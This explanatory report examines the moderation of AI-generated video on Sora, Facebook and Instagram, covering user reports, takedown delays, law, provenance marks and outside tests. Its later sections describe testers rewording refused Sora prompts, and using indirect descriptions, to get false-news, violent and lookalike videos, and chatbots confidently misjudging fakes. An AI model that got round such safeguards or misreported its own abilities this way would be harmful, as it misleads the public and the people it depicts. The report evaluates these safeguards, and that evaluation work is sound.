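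Meta says it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than current methods. It also promises to monitor accuracy afterwards. To do that, Meta will still need people to review random samples of the AI's decisions, including clips the AI left up. Reviewing only the removals would reveal clips removed by mistake but not the violations the AI missed.

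## How well do user reports and takedowns work?

A harmful clip that gets past the scans and the reviewers usually stays up until somebody reports it. OpenAI relied on user reports and takedowns for most content it did not consider high-risk. Users can report harm based on information that isn't available to any classifier. For example, a classmate or neighbour can recognise the person in a fake video.

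### From a view to a removal

For a report to work, a viewer has to see the clip, recognise that it breaks a rule and take the trouble to report it. The platform then has to review the report and agree.

Suppose one viewer in ten recognises a violation, and one in a hundred of those reports it. Each view then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a report, and the chance of at least one report after v views is:

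chance of a report = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵛ

If each viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a video, the chance of at least one report is about 1% after 12 views, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Bystanders may therefore never report a cruel video that circulates only among classmates.

Real viewers can be much less likely to report. In a decision on an AI-generated video of war damage on Facebook, the Oversight Board (2026) counted more than 700,000 views and six user reports, about one for every 117,000 views. Several commenters had pointed out that the video was AI-generated. Meta reviewed none of the six reports. When the Board took up the case, Meta said the post did not break its misinformation rule. The Board doesn't choose cases at random, so this reporting rate may be unusually low.

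A platform can also close a complaint without reviewing it because its review queue is full. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. Nobody reviewed the complaint within 48 hours, so Meta's system automatically closed the user's appeal, and the image stayed up until the Board became involved.

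### Clips that their audience likes

A recommendation system tries to show each clip to people who will enjoy it, and they are the least likely to report it. The user who collected videos of pregnant women on Sora probably got few complaints from people who sought out the profile. The complaint came from Notopoulos, who was in one of the videos.

In *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, an article for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) found many Facebook accounts devoted to sexualised AI videos of coaches and young athletes. Some users reported these videos, but Meta replied that the videos did not break its rules. It reversed its decision after Futurism followed up. A month earlier, in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse*, Christian (2026) described sending Meta a list of 19 accounts that shared such videos. The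 accounts were still up 24 hours later.

Neither article shows how often Meta wrongly rejects reports, because journalists look for failures. The coaching videos are still useful evidence because they show where the process failed. People recognised the problem and reported it, but Meta misjudged their reports. A platform could look for such mistakes by having more experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of rejected reports, and publishing how many decisions they reverse.

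### When the person in the clip is not there to complain

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second sexualised video of a woman, apparently made with AI. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's automated system flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it a few days later, and one of them appealed when it stayed up. Nobody reviewed the reports or the appeal. The user who appealed told the Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account.

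Meta's specialists looked at the video only after the Board raised the case. They left it up and restricted it to adults. Meta's rule on intimate images requires some sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a media report or a complaint from the person depicted. Meta found no such sign and told the Board that nothing indicated the woman was real. It also said the video would have broken the rule if she had reported it herself.

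The same video could therefore stay up or be removed depending on who complained, and the one person whose complaint would have decided the outcome had left the app. In June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta applied the wrong rule by treating a complaint about impersonation without consent as a question about nudity.

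The Board recommended three changes:

- Meta should treat the sexualised AI impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person did not consent.
- Users should be able to name trusted friends or relatives who can report intimate images on their behalf.
- Reporting forms everywhere should include a separate category for these fakes. At the time, Meta offered its specialised form for intimate images only in Texas and Florida.

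Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), its reply to the Board, says the first change is not "operationally feasible" under its current policy. Meta argues that some people willingly share AI images of themselves and that an age restriction may be enough in those cases. It is still considering the other two changes. Meta worries that it can't verify at scale whether friends who report an image have permission to act for somebody else, so false claims could lead it to remove images that people had chosen to share.

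That worry is reasonable, since a jealous former partner could pose as a friend. But if a woman names her helper in advance from her own account, Meta has her permission on record. This would not help someone without an account, like the woman in this case. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider reports from anyone who recognises such a person, but Meta would again have the problem of verifying those reports.

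A platform that generated the video itself could check the prompt and any uploads for signs that the clip depicts a real person, whoever sent the report. But Meta restricts who can make a privacy complaint about a clip on Vibes. According to Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*, people should complain only about images of themselves, their child under 13 or someone they legally represent. Parents can complain for a child aged 13 to 17 only if the child is physically or mentally unable to, so a 14-year-old who is too embarrassed to complain can't leave it to a parent. Anyone can still use the ordinary report link next to a clip.

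A complaint from the person depicted may not be enough either. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and another user complained, but Meta's systems did not prioritise the video for human review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). The video and its album drew more than 5,000 views. Ten months later, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the video removed because it contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

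### Letting people delete clips of themselves

People who had recorded a cameo on Sora had a more direct remedy than reporting, because they could delete any clip that used their cameo. They did not have to convince a reviewer that the clip broke a rule or wait for a stranger to notice it. They could also delete a draft before its maker posted it, which kept it out of the feed.

People could also withdraw permission to use their likeness at any time. According to OpenAI, they could stop a particular user from using their character by blocking that user's account, instead of having to delete each new clip.

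This approach requires people to check the app for clips of themselves. That is manageable for someone whose friends make a few clips a week, but a popular user who lets everyone use their likeness might appear in 1,000 clips a day. Looking at each for ten seconds would take almost three hours. OpenAI published no figures on how often people used the delete button or how quickly they found clips they objected to.

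The biggest gap was that it covered only people who had recorded a cameo. Sora later began to accept photographs of family and friends, who might never have used the app. OpenAI's safety statement did not promise them a list of the clips they appeared in.

A platform could try to close this gap by comparing the faces in new clips with those of people who have asked for protection. The Board considered something similar for Instagram but rejected it because facial recognition raises concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias. People who wanted protection would also have to give the company their face data, even if they avoided the app because they didn't trust the company.

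### What happened when Meta waited for reports

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports to find less severe violations on Facebook and Instagram, but would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations. It also raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required more than one review before a removal.

Meta wanted to make fewer moderation mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, 10% to 20% of those removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. As expected, it also found a smaller share of violations before a user reported them.

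Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence hardly changed in most categories in those first months. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases to more sharing of such material, and the second partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Even a prevalence of 0.01% means 100,000 views of such content for every billion views on the site.

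Worldwide, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A company can raise this percentage by removing only the most obvious cases, so it has to be read alongside prevalence.

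The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the policy change. The policy change doesn't account for all of this increase. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events, and a 2025 change in its reviewer training affected how reviewers labelled the samples it uses to measure prevalence.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 after Meta adjusted its proactive detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Nudity on Facebook fell in the first half of 2026 after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement. Meta attributed both decreases to better enforcement technology, not more user reports.

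### Abuse aimed at politicians

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments for its report *Safety Off*, published on 9 June 2026. The comments were aimed at 100 members of Congress and came from the six months before Meta's change and the six months after. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026).

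However, the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives enough detail to calculate how common each kind of abuse was.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
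| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The number of abusive comments more than tripled, but their share of all comments rose by only about 28%. The rates of threats and hateful conduct each rose by roughly two-thirds or more, while the rate of bullying stayed the same. For the politicians, the number of threats matters more than the rate, because 7,600 threats are no less frightening when there are also more ordinary comments. The rate is a better guide to the effect of moderation, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, which may have attracted angrier commenters.

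The researchers checked the AI models' labels by hand and found them about 79% accurate. If that means 79% of the 78,000 comments labelled abusive really were abusive, about 62,000 of them were. The increase would still be large unless the models made many more mistakes on the later comments than on the earlier ones.

Meta questioned the conclusions and said that the prevalence of hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be right. Meta's figure covers all of its users' activity, and comments about 100 politicians are such a tiny part of it that abuse of them could increase greatly without noticeably changing the figure.

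User reports did little to replace automatic removal. Between the same two periods, Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million pieces of content to 17.2 million, while user reports of harmful content rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, the increase would have offset less than 3% of the drop.

Some of that drop was an improvement, since Meta had been removing permitted posts by mistake. At the top of Meta's estimate, 20% of the 35 million earlier removals were wrong, or 7 million. Eliminating all of those mistakes would account for only 7 million of the 17.8 million fewer removals. The rest would be violations that Meta no longer removed automatically, unless people also posted fewer of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked Meta to restore proactive enforcement and publish data on how it enforces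 these rules.

This evidence shows that people don't automatically report more when a platform does less searching of its own. People who read threats under a politician's post may agree with the threats and so not report them, just as fans of a harmful video don't report it. None of this evidence comes from an AI video feed, where the company can also block clips at creation.

### What a delay costs

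Even a successful report comes late. If a clip gets most of its views soon after posting, and the number of views per hour halves every H hours, then removing it after D hours comes too late for this share of its views:

share missed = 1 − 2^(−D/H)

With a half-life of 24 hours, removal after 48 hours misses 1 − 2^(−2), or 75%. The table shows other combinations.

| Half-life of views | Removed after 1 hour | Removed after 24 hours | Removed after 48 hours |
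|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 9% | 18% |

A 48-hour response could therefore prevent most of the exposure for a clip that people watch for weeks, but almost none for a joke that fades overnight. To remove a clip with a 24-hour half-life before it gets more than 10% of its views, a platform would have to act within about three hours and 40 minutes of posting.

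The delay starts when the user posts the clip, so it includes the time before anyone reports it. If the first report arrives after a day and the platform takes another 48 hours to remove the clip, 87.5% of the views in the 24-hour example will already have happened. A Sora user who checked the app at the same time every day would find an unwanted clip an average of 12 hours after it was posted. If they deleted it immediately, about 28% of its views would already have happened.

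A platform can reduce the harm from slow reviews by not recommending a reported clip until someone has checked it. But then a group of users could hide a video they disliked by reporting it. To make this harder, the platform could give more weight to reports from people whose past reports were accurate, or pause recommendations only for reports in severe categories.

The formula treats each clip separately, but popular clips inspire copies and remixes. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, PNAS, 2023) uses a model in which each harmful post can trigger more posts. The paper finds that removal within a set time, such as 24 hours, could reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a fast-moving platform like Twitter.

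In a simplified model, each post directly triggers n others on average, where n is less than 1. One original then leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) posts in total, including itself. If new posts follow the same half-life as views, H hours, and the platform removes every post D hours after it appears, each post triggers only n × (1 − 2^(−D/H)) others on average.

For a highly contagious clip with n at 0.9 and a 24-hour half-life, removing each post after 48 hours cuts the total from 10 posts to about 3.1, a drop of 69%. Each removal prevents only a quarter of the posts that the removed post would have triggered directly, but it also prevents the further posts those would have triggered. For a clip with n at 0.3, the same delay and half-life give a drop from 1.43 to only 1.29, or 10%.

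The single-clip formula is therefore too pessimistic for clips that inspire many others, provided that the platform finds and removes every one. A company that generates all its own video can make this easier by recording which clip each remix came from, but it can't remove copies on other sites.

### What the law requires after a complaint

The Take It Down Act, a US law passed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. It covers realistic AI fakes as well as real photographs. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

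Under the Act, the person depicted can complain or authorise somebody else to do so. US platforms therefore already have to handle complaints made on someone else's behalf, which Meta finds difficult to verify. But the law applies only to nudity and sexual acts, so the video in the Board's Instagram case, which showed a woman in underwear, would probably not qualify. Neither would the fake speech by the Scottish councillor or a violent clip.

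A short deadline also encourages mistakes, because a company risks a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The law doesn't require the company to let the person who posted the image respond to the complaint. Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could misuse it to remove lawful speech.

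The European Union's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of illegal content but sets no general deadline in hours. Platforms must let anyone report such content, make a timely and careful decision, and tell the person who reported it the outcome. They must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise. On 30 November 2026, Meta made it easier for EU users to flag illegal content, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026).

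The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to have systems for removing illegal content quickly once they know about it. The Oversight Board reports that the UK has introduced a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent.

These laws leave many harmful clips to the platforms' own rules. Mocking somebody's nose or posting engagement bait is usually legal, so a viewer who objects can rely only on the company to act. Lawmakers have also started to look at the creation of sexual fakes. According to the Board, the EU has reached an agreement to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which, if it works, would stop such clips from being made before anyone has to report them.

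### Does a host's legal protection cover a video its own model made?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from lawsuits over information that someone else provided, but not over information that the company itself helped create or develop. Someone who films a false accusation and uploads it has clearly provided the video. This is less clear on an app like Sora, where the user types a sentence and the company's model produces every frame.

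Companies can argue that the generator is a tool, like a video editor, and that the user is still responsible for asking for the accusation and choosing to post the result. The opposing argument is that a short prompt leaves almost everything to the model, so the company helped to create the video in the ordinary sense of the word. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI output.

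The answer may depend on whether the harmful part came from the user or the model. If a user asks for a video of a named neighbour confessing to a crime, the false accusation is in the prompt. The company's case is much weaker if the request was harmless and the model added the harm. Cao and colleagues tested benign requests in risky subject areas and found that this does happen.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for information provided by their users, but a host can lose this protection if it learns of illegal content and fails to act promptly. The protection may not cover video that a platform generates itself, so a platform could remove a clip within minutes of a complaint and still have to defend itself in court for having generated it.

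## What happens when a video is copied to other platforms?

When a company deletes one of its videos, copies that people have already saved stay where they are. Someone may have posted one to Instagram and sent another to a group chat. The company can't remove these copies and usually doesn't know they exist.

Like any host of uploads, the new platform has no access to the prompt or any earlier refusals, so a person with 30 refused requests on Sora could look like an ordinary new user on TikTok. The account that posted the copy may also belong to someone who has never used the generator.

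Information about a clip isn't copied along with it either. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, the war video that drew 700,000 views on Facebook seems to be one that reportedly began on TikTok and that independent fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated.

### How far Sora clips spread

The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and Glorify Hitler* lists hateful Sora clips that users reposted to Instagram. The most popular, an antisemitic video, got more than 380,000 likes in six days. A fake film trailer that made light of the Holocaust got more than 290,000, and a cartoon that hinted at Holocaust denial got more than 80,000.

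The group chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how many Sora clips were hateful or what share of them were copied to other platforms. But a copy can reach a large audience. Sora reportedly had about a million users before its decline, and the top clip got more than a third as many likes on Instagram alone.

That clip used the likeness of the YouTuber Jake Paul, who had allowed its use on Sora. Deleting the clip from Sora would not have removed the copy on Instagram.

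Some accounts on other platforms specialised in one kind of clip. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on TikTok and X devoted to these videos, including one on X that had posted dozens since mid-October 2025. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes an account that kept posting fake videos of immigration raids because Facebook's algorithm brought it viewers.

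Other clips misled people about the news. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes a fake television interview about selling food stamps for cash. Fox News treated a similar fake as real in an article it later removed.

### Three ways to trace a copy

OpenAI had three tools for identifying Sora clips outside the app. One was a visible watermark, a Sora logo that moved around the picture. By March 2026 it also included the name of the clip's creator, according to OpenAI.

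Another was signed metadata, which follows an industry standard called Content Credentials. When the generator saves a clip, it attaches a short record stating that AI made the video and which company issued the record. The company signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the record is genuine and unaltered. But if the record is missing, the file looks the same as a video that never had one.

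The last tool was OpenAI's internal search. Because it matched the pictures and sound, it could still work on a copy that had lost its logo and metadata. OpenAI said it could trace videos "with high accuracy" but published no error rates.

### Watermarks that viewers miss

OpenAI said at launch that all Sora videos carried a visible watermark. By March 2026, it said only that "many outputs" did, although videos made from photographs of real people always had one when users shared them.

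Some clips left Sora unmarked without anyone tampering with them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without a watermark. The version of Sora for outside developers added neither the watermark nor the signed metadata. Other companies soon offered to remove the watermark from clips that had one.

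Even an intact watermark works only if viewers notice it and know what "Sora" means. People scrolling quickly on a phone can miss it. The Star describes a fake video of a street cook in India. The video had a Sora watermark, and its creator had disclosed in a note that it was made with AI, but accounts on X and Facebook still spread it as real.

Nearly two-thirds of more than 3,000 commenters on the food-stamp video responded as though the interview were real. The New York Times used AI tools to help classify the comments, so the figure is approximate. It may also overstate the share of viewers who were fooled, because people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting.

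### How signed metadata gets lost

The Washington Post posted a Sora clip to eight large platforms after confirming that the file contained signed metadata. None of the platforms kept the metadata on the published video. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

A platform can read a video's metadata when it receives the file, label the video and then discard the metadata. That may be enough for its own viewers, but if someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere, the label doesn't carry over and the next platform has no metadata to read.

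Later tests found more labels, but many were still missing. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit that used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what the auditor posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items, or 14%.

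In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%). Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. Both took place before the summer of 2026, when Indicator expected labelling rules to take effect in California and the European Union, so they don't measure whether those rules helped.

Companies don't all mark content as AI-generated in the same way. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's AI tool used a different metadata field from the signed records that OpenAI and Google attach. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, because they weren't checking that field.

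It is also unclear whether every Sora download contained signed metadata. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card promised it on every file. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, found it only on downloads without a visible watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found in January 2026 that its presence depended on how the user saved the clip. Each check was one person's quick test, and OpenAI may have changed the system between them.

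The Star reported that some labels also appeared only after thousands or even millions of people had watched the video. An unlabelled fake video of President Trump berating his cabinet drew more than three million views on TikTok within days.

A prompt, accurate label can help someone who might believe a false news report, but it doesn't help with an antisemitic cartoon, which nobody mistakes for real footage. The platform hosting the copy must still decide whether the clip breaks its rules.

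### A search that other platforms couldn't use

OpenAI's internal search avoided many of these problems, but only its staff could use it. If someone posted an unmarked Sora clip on Instagram, Instagram's reviewers would have had to ask OpenAI where it came from.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a website where anyone can check whether an image came from OpenAI's tools. The site checks for signed metadata and for SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. The watermark is embedded in the picture itself and can often survive changes that destroy metadata. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the service to audio and let other companies build the check into their own systems.

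A platform could run this kind of check on every upload, but the service doesn't cover video, and it began after the Sora app had closed. It also gives no verdict when it finds neither signal, because a file may have lost them, so their absence is weak evidence that a picture is real.

### Asking a chatbot whether a clip is real

Some viewers who doubt a video ask a chatbot about it. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a study for the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, tested how well this works. The researchers made 20 Sora videos promoting false claims and showed each to three chatbots, with and without the visible watermark. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. The table shows how often the chatbots failed to identify the video as AI-generated.

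| Chatbot | Without a watermark | With a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots relied heavily on the watermark, and Grok mistook one for the logo of a nonexistent broadcaster called "Sora News". When the watermark was missing, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fabricated claim that a six-year-old had been arrested.

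The percentages include answers in which a chatbot declined to judge. Such answers don't help the viewer, but they do less harm than a confident mistake. The test also had no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. The test shows that the chatbots missed these fakes, but it doesn't measure how well they could tell fake videos from real ones.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limit in only 2.5% of tests. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora clip with its signed metadata intact, ChatGPT replied that the clip had no such metadata. A program that reads the metadata directly would have found it.

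These were consumer chatbots from almost a year ago, not moderation systems, so the failure rates don't apply to a platform's own classifiers. The results still matter because users ask Grok such questions on X, where many copied clips end up. Many of the false claims would also have been easy to turn into video, since NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* had found that Sora made clips for 16 of 20 such claims.

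### When another tool made the video

A platform that hosts videos can't rely on a video generator's safeguards, because its users may choose a generator that has few or none. *Facebook Is Hosting Huge Numbers of Horrifying AI-Generated Videos* (Christian, 2026) describes many Facebook accounts that posted a stream of AI videos of violence against children. The investigation doesn't show which generators made the videos or whether Meta's were among them.

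If people had made such videos on Sora, OpenAI could have changed the generator's safeguards. When people make them with an outside tool, Facebook can only check uploads, review reports and act against accounts. Hash matching can block copies of videos Facebook has removed, but Facebook must judge each newly generated video separately.

The missing prompt was only part of the problem, though. Each account had posted many similar videos, so checking the whole profile could have revealed the pattern. While Futurism was preparing its report, Meta removed one account that the journalists had pointed out. Christian later found it back online with its videos, and it disappeared again after Futurism asked about it. Better provenance data would not have stopped Meta from restoring the account, a decision the company didn't explain.

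### Whose job is it?

After reports of fake immigration raid videos made with Sora, the Business & Human Rights Centre invited OpenAI to respond. In the Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid* (2025), the company says that deceptive content "requires an ecosystem-wide effort" because people make and share AI videos with many different tools. It also points to its watermarks, metadata and internal search.

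OpenAI is right that it couldn't solve the problem alone. Signed metadata is of little use to viewers if every platform discards it, and stricter rules on Sora wouldn't stop someone from using another generator. But OpenAI chose to sell some downloads without watermarks, leave both marks off the developer version and keep its search private, and it could have changed those policies without waiting for the rest of the industry.

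In Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), a Verge article about the app's closure, Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, said Sora had made people unsure whether to believe what they saw. He added that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone." The Business & Human Rights Centre reposted part of the article under a headline about critics' complaints of a "lack of redress".

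Gregory's complaint is mainly about public trust, but the app's closure also meant that people with a cameo lost the list of clips that used it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explains how users can export the clips they made and says that the company will then permanently delete their data. It describes no similar option for the people shown in those clips, so a user may keep a video of someone who can no longer check whether it exists.

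Deleting the data removes the original videos, which many of the people shown in them would want. It may also destroy the prompts and account records that could identify who made a harmful copy. OpenAI doesn't say whether its internal search will still work on old clips after the deletion.

For someone shown in a fake video that is already on Facebook, Sora's closure changed less than critics suggest, because deleting a clip from Sora never removed copies on other sites. That person has to complain to each site separately, and the 48-hour removal deadline in US law covers only intimate images. If five sites have a copy and each has an 80% chance of removing it after a complaint, the chance that all five copies are removed is about 33%, assuming the sites decide independently.

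## What did outside tests of deployed systems find?

Most of the accuracy figures for Sora come from OpenAI, which wrote the rules, collected the prompts and graded the results. Journalists and campaign groups tested the app in the weeks after the launch. Their tests were small, but used the same app as other users had, with all its safeguards running.

### False news stories

On 14 October 2025, two NewsGuard analysts took the 20 most recent false news claims from the company's database, skipping six that centred on named public officials because Sora was already supposed to refuse videos of public figures. They asked Sora for a video of each claim and, if it refused, reworded the request up to twice. Sora made videos of 11 claims on the first attempt and 16 of the 20 (80%) by the third.

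With only 20 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval accounts for chance but not for how the claims were chosen. All of them had spread online in the previous three weeks, and they don't represent what ordinary users request.

If we count requests instead of claims, Sora refused slightly more than half. This assumes the analysts tried both rewordings on the four claims that never produced a video, for a total of 33 to 38 requests. The refusals gave little protection against a user who tried again.

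The refusals follow no obvious pattern. Sora refused to make videos of four false claims, two of them medical, one about the National Guard and one about an attack on a synagogue, but it made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) also found, in a brief trial, that Sora refused many prompts but made videos supporting conspiracy theories.

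The prompt filter had the best chance of stopping NewsGuard's videos, because the first requests stated the false claims directly. To do so, it would have needed a regularly updated list of debunked claims, like the one NewsGuard used. The output check had less evidence to use, because most of the videos imitated news broadcasts. NewsGuard counted each video as soon as Sora made it, so the test doesn't show whether the feed scan or human reviewers would have caught any of them later.

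In a separate test, the analysts asked Sora for videos of a few public figures. Sora refused requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October an indirect description produced a man who looked like him. Checking faces in the output against those of well-known people could have caught this. The same description no longer worked on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem within a week. Similar attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

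### Accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds

The campaign group Ekō published its test on 21 November 2025. Its researchers opened four new accounts, giving the users' ages as 13 or 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. They used simple prompts to make 22 harmful videos, including depictions of drug use, school shootings, suggestions of self-harm and racist caricatures.

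The figure of 22 is hard to interpret because Ekō's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI Sora 2* puts the success rate in Ekō's report at 61%. If that is right, the researchers made about 36 requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 45% to 75%.

The accounts had declared that their users were teenagers, so errors in OpenAI's age prediction don't explain these failures. Drugs and guns are visible on screen, so an output check with a strict threshold for teenagers could have stopped many of the videos.

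The racial stereotypes are harder to block. Ekō found that Sora portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive even when the prompt didn't mention race, so a prompt filter had nothing to detect. An output check would also have difficulty catching them, because one video of an armed boy doesn't reveal a bias. OpenAI could find the bias by running the same prompt many times before release and checking whether it keeps producing Black boys in these roles.

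Ekō also found that the feed recommended antisemitic, racist and violent clips to the new accounts. These clips must have passed the prompt filter, the output check, the feed scan and the extra filter for teenagers. Recommending such clips to a teenager is a more serious failure than generating a single bad one on request, because the teenager didn't ask for them.

It is unclear how common such clips were, because Ekō's announcement gives examples but doesn't say how many clips its researchers watched. Ekō reports seeing them within minutes of signing up, whereas flyingpenguin, describing the same research, mentions three hours of browsing. At ten seconds per clip, researchers would see a few dozen clips in a few minutes and more than 1,000 in three hours, and one harmful clip in the first 30 would be a much worse result than one in 1,000.

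### A rating for parents

Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers on 23 October 2025. It gave ChatGPT a milder rating, "High Risk". Its testers imitate how young people use a product and supplement their own prompts with industry benchmarks, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The rating is a judgement of the whole product, and it can't be turned into a failure rate because the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts.

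Several of the complaints are about missing features more than failed filters. Parents could turn off the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages, but they couldn't see what their child was making or who had access to their child's cameo. Sora also made light-hearted videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders without pointing the user to help. A better output check would have withheld those videos, but the request may be a sign that a teenager is in trouble, and a refusal alone doesn't help them.

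Common Sense Media also found "unacceptable risks" for under-18s in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The group tested Grok's app, website and X account, including image and video generation. Sora and Grok both got the worst rating, so the ratings don't show which was more dangerous.

Common Sense Media (2025) advised against anyone under 18 using Meta AI, but its assessment concerned chatbot companions and came out in August 2025, a month before Vibes opened inside the Meta AI app. NewsGuard and Ekō tested Sora, so their results don't show how well Vibes blocks harmful requests either.

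### Violent clips that had already escaped

404 Media looked at Sora videos that people had already posted elsewhere, including the X account with dozens of strangulation videos. Most of these lasted about ten seconds. We don't know how many requests the makers needed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from this evidence.

The account's three dozen clips are unlikely to have got through by luck alone. In OpenAI's own test, the safety system missed 4.9% of violent and gory videos. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, three dozen clips would have taken about 730 attempts. The account's owner may have made that many attempts or collected clips from several makers, but more likely, somebody had found a type of request the checks routinely missed.

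The output check should have caught these clips. The violence was plainly visible for much of each video, so it couldn't have fallen between the sampled frames, and recognising it required no knowledge of the people or events shown. Some post titles on X named the act, so a basic text classifier there could have found those posts without examining the video.

### Why OpenAI's own figures look better

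OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safety system blocked more than 95% of unsafe content in each of six categories. Chance alone can't explain the gap between that figure and Ekō's result. If Ekō had requested only the kind of violence in OpenAI's test, 36 attempts would have produced fewer than two videos on average, and getting 22 would have taken about 450.

The results differ partly because the testers applied different rules. OpenAI's six categories don't include drug use or false news. A video of a teenager holding a gun in a school corridor might not count as unsafe in the violence category if it contains no gore. Ekō also judged its videos against Sora's distribution guidelines, which were stricter than the rules on what people could make.

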